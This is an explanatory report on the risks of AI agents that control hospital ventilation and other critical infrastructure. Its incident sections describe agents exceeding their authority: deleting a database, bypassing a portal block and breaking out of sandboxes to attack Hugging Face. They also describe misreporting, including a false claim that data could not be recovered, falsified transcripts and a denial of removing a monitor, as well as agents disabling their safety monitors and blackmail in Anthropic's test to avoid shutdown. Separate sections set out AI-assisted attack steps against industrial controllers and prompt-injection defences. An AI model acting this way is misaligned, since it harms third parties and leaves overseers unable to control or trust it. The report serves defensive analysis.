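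The controllers' built-in limits did not cover some harmful conditions. In the heating process, the harmful condition began at 130°C, but the automatic trip acted only above 135°C. Agents kept the temperature above 130°C for 30 seconds in 20 of the 36 runs in which they had changed a relevant value. In the hospital, an alarm that sounds only when the pressure difference has disappeared could miss a difference too weak to protect the corridor.

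GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while each of the other four models succeeded in 5 to 15. GPT-5.5 also turned 38 of its 40 relevant changes into lasting harm, compared with 37 of 97 for the others combined. The controllers' resistance therefore offered little protection against GPT-5.5. Zhou and colleagues counted a refusal to attack as a failure, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model lacked the ability.

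#### What an agent with working tools can skip

The hospital agent doesn't have to find the controller or learn its protocol, because the hospital has given it a tool that changes setpoints, so the difficulties that stopped 98 of the runs wouldn't protect the isolation room. A better comparison is the 137 runs that made a relevant change, of which 75 (54.7 per cent) succeeded. Zhou and colleagues also ran 60 attacks on software controllers that all used the same simple protocol. Every run changed a relevant value, and half produced a lasting harmful condition.

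A rate of about one half can't be applied directly to the hospital. The attacking agents could try one change, watch the result and try another, while the author of a planted paragraph may get only one command. But slowing a fan could be simpler than balancing four tanks. The rate still shows that a hospital shouldn't count on the ventilation controller to cancel out a bad setpoint.

Agents caused lasting harm more often when they had more information about the process. Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 runs on two PLCs and three processes, this time giving the agents more information about the state of the process and the control loop. The agents had already read data successfully every time, so they could not improve on that. Once they had made a relevant change, they went on to cause lasting harm in 57 of 89 runs (64.0 per cent), up from 38 of 86 (44.2 per cent). The hospital agent's access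 to the sensor history helps it diagnose a stuffy room, but would be just as useful to someone trying to keep the pressure wrong. The researchers recommend that access to detailed readings should not automatically include permission to change settings.

The test left out much of what an attacker would face in a real plant. The researchers gave the agents network access, so the results don't show whether an agent could have broken in. They also simulated the processes and wrote the control programs, which left values that affect the process open to change. No operators were watching, and no equipment could break. The 75 successes were simulated conditions lasting 30 seconds, which might cause anything from no damage to serious damage, depending on the real plant.

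### Why physical harm is harder to undo

The hospital can restore the fan's setpoint as easily as an administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't bring back air that has already reached the corridor. Nassi and colleagues' risk ratings reflect this difference. They rated the effect of opening the windows on the user's daily life as minor, because the user can close them again, but the effect on safety as severe, because a burglar might get in first. Anyone who judges such commands by how easily the setting can be reversed will underestimate the harm they can do.

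#### Timing

Slowing the extract fan in an empty room may do no harm, and a technician may need it slowed to change a filter. The same command is dangerous once a patient has moved in. A rule that checks only the size of the change would allow both commands or block both, so it must also check whether a patient is in the room.

Some harm takes time to develop, which gives people a chance to step in. The 40 PLCBench runs that produced an abnormal condition but not the full 30 seconds of harm suggest that operators may have time to respond, though Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how much. Other harm is immediate, such as a robot arm striking someone.

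Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can also cause harm. If the agent lowers the extract airflow for a filter change and a security program then blocks its command to raise the airflow again, the room stays unsafe. Cancelling the agent's login after an attack doesn't repair anything either, because the controller will keep working towards the last setpoint it received until someone changes it.

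#### Repairs and restarts

The hospital can't simply disconnect the controller of an occupied isolation room, reinstall its software and return it the next day, as a technician could with an office computer that behaves strangely. Switching the controller off might stop the extract fan and so cause the condition the attacker wanted. Before disconnecting it, staff may have to move the patient or arrange for an engineer to run the fan by hand.

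Installing a security update carries a similar risk because the update could change how the controller behaves. Engineers need time to test the update with the fans and dampers that the controller runs, so a known flaw may stay unpatched until the next planned shutdown. Until then, the hospital has to protect the controller by limiting who and what can send it commands.

#### False readings

A controller acts on its sensor's reading, which can differ from the actual pressure. If the sensor wrongly shows a large pressure difference, the controller may slow the extract fan to bring the reading back to its target. The operator's screen will then show the target value while air flows out into the corridor. The agent's sensor history will contain the same false reading, so asking the agent to check the room won't reveal the problem.

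A hijacked agent can also hide the harm without tampering with a sensor, by telling nurses that the pressure is normal. The hospital needs at least one way to check the pressure without relying on the agent or the controller's sensor. A separate mechanical gauge beside the door would let a nurse see the problem before going in.

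## Agents that cause harm without an attacker

An AI agent can make a hospital room unsafe even if nobody has planted an instruction or stolen a login. Four kinds of agent behavior can cause this, and they require different fixes.

In a plain error, the agent tries to do what its user wants but gets something wrong. For example, a nurse reports that treatment room 4 is stuffy, and the hospital agent raises the airflow in room 14.

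An agent can also meet the wording of its goal while defeating the purpose, which engineers call specification gaming. For example, if the facilities manager tells the agent to cut the ventilation plant's energy use by a tenth, the agent might do so by reducing the fresh air in occupied patient rooms.

An agent acts outside its authorised scope when it does something its owner has not allowed, often because this helps it finish a job. For example, if a building management system rejects an agent's request to change a setpoint, the agent might find an engineer's password in an old e-mail and log in as her.

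An agent deceives when it has the correct information but gives a false account that helps it do what it is doing. The hospital agent might write in its weekly summary that every occupied room kept its normal airflow, although its context shows that it lowered the airflow in several. A false statement alone doesn't prove deception, because language models also make mistakes. An investigator would check whether the agent had the correct information and read its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do.

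These definitions describe what an agent does and leave open whether it wants anything. The hospital could catch the plain error by checking room numbers, but it would need to add a rule about fresh air to the energy target. To stop the agent from using the engineer's password, the hospital needs limits the agent can't get around. It can detect the false summary only from records the agent can't edit.

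### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. According to his public posts, he had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Lemkin discovered the loss himself while working with the agent.

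The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would separate live databases from those used for development.

The deletion was outside the agent's authorised scope, because Lemkin had forbidden changes. The false statement about recovery is harder to classify. It would be an error if the agent never checked whether recovery was possible, which may be what happened. The agent's later explanation that it had "panicked" doesn't establish the cause, since a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without knowing why it acted. Lemkin would have lost the data for good if he had believed the agent.

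### A place in a gym class

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had tampered with an Australian gym's booking system. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded the next day with a public notice. The assistant had reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had asked for a booking but had not explicitly approved these methods.

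The Directorate treats the case as specification gaming. The assistant also acted outside its scope, because its user had no authority over another customer's place. The assistant couldn't reverse the removal. The gym's staff might have been able to restore the customer's place, but only before the class. The Directorate doesn't record who noticed the changes or how long that took.

The person harmed had no dealings with the assistant. At the hospital, an agent trying to satisfy one nurse could similarly divert air from the ward next door.

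### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching Australian spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a portal where researchers normally look up aggregated statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent exploited a flaw to get around the block. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

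OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the case as possibly the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website.

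Nobody in Australia noticed at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents released to parliament:

- On 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into the portal.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach during a review of past agent activity.
- On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI sent an e-mail to an address for tip-offs from the public.
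- On 11 September, Services Australia's staff found the e-mail in a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September, they confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more facts before telling anyone. He conceded that the response "was not good enough". He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

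Taking the portal offline prevented further access, but it couldn't undo what the agent had already read. OpenAI describes the contents as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. If they had been patient records, the same 83 days would have been much more serious.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Almost all the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these 198.

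OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without internet access. The agents set up their message board on a shared server that supplied software packages and used previously unknown flaws in that server to reach the internet.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how each agent had found its code. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the codes were found, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

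The incident involved all four kinds of conduct. The agents were wrong about the scorer, and they pursued a passing score rather than the skill it was supposed to measure. They attacked a company unrelated to their task. They also worked on ways to falsify their transcripts, the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, all on a small scale. In the reasoning the researchers read, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people.

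Some agents recognised that they had no authority for the attack. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Another wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." However, Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the message board as the attack grew, and that more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one, and obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using a language model to sort its security alerts. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on those servers, and OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion the next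 day. The programmer Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI discovered the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face already had.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It found no tampering with its public models. But it could not make the copied data secret again, and some agents had put private test data in a public dataset. During the investigation, commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines.

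Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and focused on events from 7 to 13 July. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They did not verify OpenAI's separate account, which is the main source for events before and after that week.

Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a little-used German programming wiki. OpenAI's agents had used it as a message board for about two months, sharing advice on cheating and hiding their behaviour. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page.

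### Disclosures since October 2026

OpenAI has continued to find earlier incidents. Its review covers about 50 petabytes of data, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by the time of Kwon's testimony. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but discovered or disclosed them only months later.

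NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports two newer cases involving OpenAI's own monitoring. On 3 October, OpenAI had told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to send messages on the workplace chat application. While repairing a testing system, the agent switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. Switching them off followed the wording of the instruction but defeated its purpose.

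Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. The denial looks like deception, but the agent may not have registered what it had removed. OpenAI wrote that it doesn't "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior." It is still trying to determine whether the agents followed instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring.

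### Anthropic's staged test

Before most of these incidents, Anthropic tested whether agents might behave like disloyal employees. For *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, it gave 16 models from several companies ordinary business goals and the job of handling e-mail at invented firms. In the best-known scenario, a model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. Direct instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

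The researchers contrived the scenario, placing the threat and the secret close together in a small set of e-mails and leaving the model few other ways to protect its position. Real offices contain far more irrelevant information and usually offer other options, such as asking a manager. Anthropic acknowledged these limits and knew of no such blackmail in real use. The 96 per cent rate therefore shows that a model could choose blackmail in a scenario arranged to favour it, but not how often an office agent would.

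Anthropic has since reported that later Claude models stopped blackmailing people in this test. Better training may explain the improvement, but the models may also have recognised a famous scenario. In the original study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it stated that the situation was a test.

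The intrusion into Hugging Face is stronger evidence of what agents may do than Anthropic's scenario, because the agents broke into a real company and no researcher had scripted the opportunity. But it doesn't confirm the motive in that scenario, because the agents were pursuing a test score and some risked ending their own runs to help the others.

### The dispute over cause

Some researchers mostly blame the companies. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that OpenAI's sandboxes were extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, attributes the Hugging Face attack to negligence rather than to a super-capable AI.

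According to OpenAI's own timeline, one of its teams saw in late May that an agent was using the improvised message board and reaching the internet. When agents overloaded the package server in July, the security team repaired it and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know the message board was significant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI also had software that monitored agents' chains of thought, but didn't run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

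Other researchers see the attack as a case of agents pursuing goals past the limits people set. One of the independent investigators, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. On this reading, the weak sandbox explains how the agents got out but not why they attacked a third party after recognising they had no authority to do so. OpenAI found that attempts to probe beyond the permitted environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The training rewarded some of this behaviour.

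That finding is compatible with Misra's view. Training can reward behaviour the developer never intended, so agents can exceed their instructions by doing what they learned to do. Calling an agent "misaligned" also does not imply malice. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

How far good containment would solve the problem remains disputed. In a later test, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. This suggests that ordinary precautions matter a great deal, but OpenAI designed the test after the event, and a reduction of that size still leaves some risk. Isolation also couldn't fully protect the Medicare portal, because an agent researching public spending needs the internet. In the October cases, agents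 disabled some of the monitoring that containment depends on.

According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish several facts after such incidents, including which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes address the cause. These answers would do more to settle the dispute than another description of the attack.

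The two readings support different remedies, but they also share several.

| Remedy | Reading that supports it | Equivalent at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible | Agents pursue goals past their limits | The agent reports that it can't save a tenth of the energy safely |
| Train agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents | Agents pursue goals past their limits | A purchasing agent can't approve a ventilation change |
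| Isolate tests and close known routes out | Careless containment | Engineers test the agent on a copy of the building system |
| Penalise companies that neglect reasonable precautions | Careless containment | The supplier has a legal reason to fix known faults |
| Monitor actions and give someone authority to stop the agent | Both | An engineer can suspend its access and restore safe settings |
| Notify affected organisations quickly | Both | The supplier calls before it has every fact |

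OpenAI is training agents to stop safely when a task is broken and building stronger isolation for its tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Aleksandar Valjarevic, whose company HelpAG sells security services, told Khaleej Times (*As AI agent use grows in the UAE*, 2026) that such incidents "should not be happening" when organisations apply basic controls.

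Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that in November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review. One is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents. Another is to explore a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The government has not published the review's findings, and it plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

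A hospital that rents a model can't retrain it, so whichever interpretation is correct, most of its own remedies are ways to contain the agent. It can add a minimum airflow requirement to the energy target, keep passwords out of the mailboxes the agent reads, and limit the agent's permissions. It should also run the monitor under a login the agent can't use and compare the agent's summaries with the controllers' records.

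## How one fault or attack can reach many organisations at once

A hospital that contains its own agent well is still exposed to faults it shares with other hospitals. The agent's supplier may run the same software in hundreds of buildings, all using one language model and receiving the same updates. Ambulances can take patients to another hospital if the ventilation fails in one, but not if it fails in every hospital in the region on the same afternoon, and there won't be enough engineers to visit every site. A business risk becomes a national one when an essential service fails in so many places that other providers can't replace it and repair crews can't keep up.

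Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing its ventilation because of an agent. If the failures are independent, one hospital a year fails on average, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is below one in a million. Now suppose all 100 use one vendor, whose software has a 1 per cent chance per year of failing at all of them at once. The average is still one hospital a year, but about once a century all 100 fail together. Each hospital's own risk assessment would show the same 1 per cent in both cases.

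### Shared cause and cascade

A shared cause is a single fault or attack that directly affects many operators because they use the same model, connector or vendor. In a cascade, one system fails and brings down others that depend on it, even if they run different software.

Hospitals can be exposed to the same failure without knowing it, because competing vendors may build their agents on the same model. A hospital that bought from two vendors as a precaution could still lose both agents if the model provider's service failed. Even agents built on different models may be vulnerable to the same prompt injection attacks, since many of the attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition also worked on other companies' models.

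The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a cascade. Power plants in southern Spain disconnected one after another, removing an estimated 2.2 gigawatts of generation in about 20 seconds. Voltage rose as plants dropped out, which made more of them disconnect, and the grid of both countries collapsed within half a minute of the first losses. The failure spread through the grid that connected the plants, so they didn't need to have a fault in common.

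Operators need different protections against failures that share a cause and failures that cascade from one organisation to another. They can limit how many organisations a shared cause affects at once by using a variety of systems and staggering updates. Spare capacity and the ability to run independently limit how far a cascade spreads.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The best precedent for one fault reaching many organisations is the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024, which involved no attacker or AI agent. CrowdStrike, a US security company, sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. That day, it sent a faulty settings file to Windows computers running Falcon. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the file required 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed, and many machines crashed again each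 time they restarted.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had already crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand because the computers couldn't start up to download a correction. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software couldn't catch up with the changes. The shared cause had therefore also started a cascade inside the airline. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined. They couldn't confirm which of these used Falcon, and CrowdStrike rejected the findings.

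Customers could already delay new versions of Falcon, but not the settings files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since begun to release these files in stages and given customers more control over them. An AI agent's vendor can similarly rewrite the agent's standing instructions or switch to a newer model without customers installing anything. A hospital that tested its agent in March may be running a different one in April, and so may the vendor's other customers.

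A faulty agent might also be harder to notice than a crashed computer. If an update made agents treat missing occupancy data as proof that a room was empty, they would keep answering e-mail and closing work orders while they cut the airflow to patients. Releasing updates in stages would limit the damage only if someone checked the first few hospitals before the vendor updated the rest. It would also delay fixes for known weaknesses at the last hospitals.

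### Ten thousand buildings at the same moment

Suppose one vendor's agents run 10,000 large buildings across continental Europe. A faulty update, or an attacker who controls the vendor's server, makes every agent turn up the cooling at once. If each building draws 300 kilowatts more, total demand rises by 3 gigawatts.

An electricity grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 cycles per second (50 Hz). To stop the fall, operators pay power plants and batteries to hold a frequency containment reserve, which responds automatically and must deliver its full output within 30 seconds. Operators in continental Europe historically sized this reserve for a "reference incident" of 3,000 megawatts (3 GW) in either direction, roughly the output of two of the largest nuclear reactors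 (Italy's energy regulator ARERA, 2025).

The operators have been moving to a probabilistic method for sizing the reserve. *Methodology for performing the probabilistic dimensioning of FCR in CE synchronous area*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, aims for a reserve that falls short no more than once in 20 years. The operators' agreement, ENTSO-E's *SAFA Policy on Load Frequency Control and Reserves*, records an 18 December 2025 amendment to its article on the size of the reserve. The EU's 2017 regulation on grid operation still requires the reserve to cover at least the 3,000 MW incident, so the new method can make it larger but not smaller.

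The 10,000 buildings would therefore use up the minimum reserve, but the grid should survive. If a large power plant then failed, however, none of that minimum would be left to cover the loss. Even a bigger imbalance wouldn't necessarily cause a blackout, because operators have further defences, including automatically disconnecting some customers when the frequency falls to 49 Hz. ENTSO-E (2022) tested its defence plan in simulations with imbalances of up to 10 per cent of total load, or as much as 44 GW.

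#### What researchers found about coordinated demand

Soltan, Mittal and Poor proposed this kind of attack in 2018 in *BlackIoT*. They simulated an attacker who hijacks internet-connected air conditioners and heaters and switches them on together. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1 per cent rise in demand overloaded some power lines. These disconnected and shifted their load onto other lines, until 263 lines had failed and 86 per cent of demand was cut off. The attacker would have needed about 210,000 air conditioners, which at roughly 1 kW each would add about 0.2 GW of demand. This is far below the 3 GW in the example because the harm came from overloaded lines rather than a shortage of generation.

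*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) disputed how likely such a collapse was. It modelled the grid's protective equipment in more detail and applied the model to a North American system with more than 5,000 connection points. Attacks could split the grid or force operators to disconnect some customers, but the protections prevented a complete blackout in a wide variety of cases.

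*MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) argues in response that an attacker who knows the state of the grid can do more damage by choosing when and where to switch devices on. Cardenas worked on both papers, so the second refines the first rather than reversing it. All three studies are simulations, and their results depend on the grid model and on what the attacker knows. Together they suggest that 3 GW is a poor threshold for danger, because a smaller change near a weak part of the grid could do more harm than 3 GW spread evenly across Europe. The Spanish blackout also supports this view.

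#### Assumptions that could fail

The example needs several things to be true at once.

| Assumption | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| One vendor's agents control 10,000 large buildings on this grid | Most language models still work on office networks, and a vendor's customers may be on several grids |
| Each building can add 300 kW | On a cool night there may be little to cool, and on a very hot day the chillers may already be at full power |
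| Every agent does the same thing | Buildings give their agents different instructions, and a model's output varies |
| The equipment obeys | Local controllers limit or delay the change, or staff override it |
| All the changes happen within seconds | Agents act at different times, and many chillers wait several minutes between starts |
| The grid is otherwise healthy | If other faults have already used part of the reserve, less than 3 GW could exhaust it |

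Timing probably matters most. If the same 3 GW arrived evenly over 15 minutes, demand would rise by 200 MW a minute, and operators would have time to bring in slower reserves. Agents that acted independently on nurses' complaints would spread out the increase in this way. They would act at the same time if they all followed commands from the vendor's server or responded to the same event.

A harmless event could make many agents act at once. If every agent has orders to save money and the price of electricity drops at two o'clock, they may all start cooling their buildings then. A vendor can prevent this by adding a random delay of several minutes in each building, provided the delay runs in software that the agent can't change. The vendor also has to stagger the recovery when buildings have gone without cooling, because switching it all back on together can cause a second surge in demand.

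### What attackers have done with AI

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. It asked Dragos to examine those from a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what happened after the attacker got into the utility's office network in January:

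1. The attacker told Claude to explore the office network.
2. Claude found a server running vNode, a gateway that passes data between control systems and office systems. The attacker had given it no information about industrial equipment, but it recognised the server as a possible route to the pumps.
3. Claude noticed that the gateway's login page required only a password. It read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled a list of default passwords and others based on the utility.
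4. Claude ran an automated attack that tried these passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

Dragos analysed more than 350 items, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written, and they are strong evidence that AI did much of the technical work. One script had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, and Claude kept revising it when something failed. However, the script's techniques were already public. Cybersecurity Dive reports that, according to Gambit, the attacker broke into several of the other victims by hand.

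Dragos sells software for monitoring industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in advising that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough. But it also says, against that interest, that it has not seen AI autonomously disrupting infrastructure in real attacks. The attacker began with no apparent interest in control systems or knowledge of them, and AI supplied both within hours. More intruders could therefore try to reach such systems, even if each attempt is no more sophisticated than before.

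#### The warning about Siemens controllers

In August 2026 five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were preparing to use one method against many operators. The warning covers five families of PLCs, including some safety controllers. The attackers use internet scanning services to find exposed controllers. They then run AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, that can read and change a controller's memory. Many of the targets still have default passwords or no password.

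The agencies assess that the attackers are probably exploring targets, testing their methods and preparing to disrupt equipment later. The agencies don't name the attackers or any victim, and they describe only damage that these scripts could cause. A script that works on one badly protected controller may work on thousands, and the risk is national because factories, power systems, water utilities, chemical plants, food producers and commercial buildings use the same controllers.

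The operators with the fewest staff may be hit first. John Watters of the security company iCounter told SC Media that a typical small water utility has one IT person responsible for everything from e-mail to the PLCs. If an attack reaches many such utilities in the same week, outside specialists will have to decide which to help first.

Other attackers have already caused physical disruption. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that over six months they disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing loss of pressure and flooding, and shut down a British power plant for four days. The effects were limited. Some towns told residents to boil their water, and the British plant's shutdown didn't affect the country's wider electricity supply. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI. Axios' *AI is supercharging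 hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports that the devices in the Siemens warning played a key role in the US water attacks, but this doesn't establish that AI-generated scripts caused the disruption.

### Attack planning in simulations

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a test of how well ten AI models plan attacks on water and power systems. The researchers gave each model the target, the attacker's existing access, the possible actions and the goal of the attack. The model had to put the actions in a workable order, and a simulator checked the result. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 16,980 tests, made up of 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 complete plans and 576 simulator runs.

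Press accounts disagree about which models did best. Infobae reports that three models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, while the three "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced, managed only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. According to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, both groups were frontier models:

| Models | Success rate for complete plans |
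|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Better of two foreign open-weight models | 36.2% |
| Better of two US open-weight models | 5.2% |

Key4biz's version is more convincing because it accounts for all ten models and gives each frontier model's score. Frenos hasn't named the models, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test or find out why such similar systems scored so differently.

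The models didn't have to find a target or break into anything, and some plans left out necessary steps or relied on access that the attacker didn't have. Frenos also has an interest in alarming results because, according to SecurityWeek, it sells simulated attacks on customers' industrial networks. SecurityWeek also reports that the chief executive of Dragos sits on Frenos's advisory board, so the two companies' warnings are not fully independent.

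Booz Allen, a US consulting firm that also sells security services, tested more of the process on real equipment. It built a mock factory in its laboratory and told AI models only where the network's boundaries were. Help Net Security reports that the models achieved all eight attack goals and, in one run, got from the outer defences into the control zone in just over 16 minutes. They mostly used default passwords and the equipment's own protocols. People had to approve any physical action, so the test doesn't show what the models would have done unsupervised.

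AI still needs human help to adapt some attacks to new targets. The security company Forescout used Claude to modify an attack on one industrial controller so that it would work on another device, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The adapted attack worked in the laboratory, but the researchers noted significant hurdles to repeating it without human guidance.

### Why attackers would want an operator's own agent

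In Monterrey, Claude picked out the vNode server because it connected the office to the control systems. The hospital agent also connects the two, and it already has a working login. An attacker who gets into the hospital's office network might only need to e-mail the agent to reach the building management system, instead of having to guess a password.

One such connection can give access to a lot of equipment. In Booz Allen's test, a model found a gateway with open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. It worked out that it could command those controllers and make the operators' screens show false readings. The hospital agent has similar powers, since it both changes setpoints and tells staff whether a room is safe. The PLCBench experiments suggest that its access to past sensor readings would also help an attacker.

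The US agencies advise owners of Siemens controllers to watch for traffic that looks automated, commands outside working hours and changes without a matching work order. These signs would be little help in spotting a hijacked hospital agent, because the agent normally sends automated commands at any hour. If the attacker has planted a false work order, the change will also appear to have a matching one.

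Neither the Mexican attack nor the Siemens warning involved an operator's own agent, so this risk is an inference from what those attackers looked for. Attackers would have more reason to target a vendor as more operators bought from it. To attack 100 hospitals with separate systems, an attacker has to find a way into each one, but if one vendor can change the instructions of all 100 hospitals' agents from one server, the attacker needs to break into only that server.

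## Separating what an agent reads from what it may do

Developers can make a model harder to fool, but they can't guarantee that it will never follow a planted instruction. Engineers can therefore assume that a malicious work order will eventually fool the model, and build the surrounding software so that the work order still can't change the airflow or send a message.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. The rule covers answers as well as tool calls, because a link in an answer can leak data and a misleading answer can affect what an agent does next.

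An agent that follows this rule doesn't have to recognise an attack to stop it, as a filter does, so an attacker gains little by rewording the planted text. But the rule makes the agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's kind of model can offer reliable guarantees, so they deliberately rule out some tasks in each of their six patterns.

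### Six design patterns

An action-selector agent turns a request into a command from a fixed list and never sees the result. If a nurse writes that a room is stuffy, the agent could pick "report an airflow fault", and ordinary software would carry out the command. The agent never reads work orders, so instructions planted in one can't hijack it. But it can't read sensor data either, so it can't diagnose anything.

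In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the scaffolding blocks any call that isn't on the list. If a user asks an assistant to e-mail today's schedule to his boss, text planted in the calendar can't add a second e-mail or change the address, but it can rewrite the message. The agent also can't change its plan when it learns something new.

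The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no harmful tools and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers. If the task is to find this month's invoices, a malicious file can trick the model reading it into labeling it an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent reads the other files. Because no model reads two files together, the agent could miss a contradiction between them.

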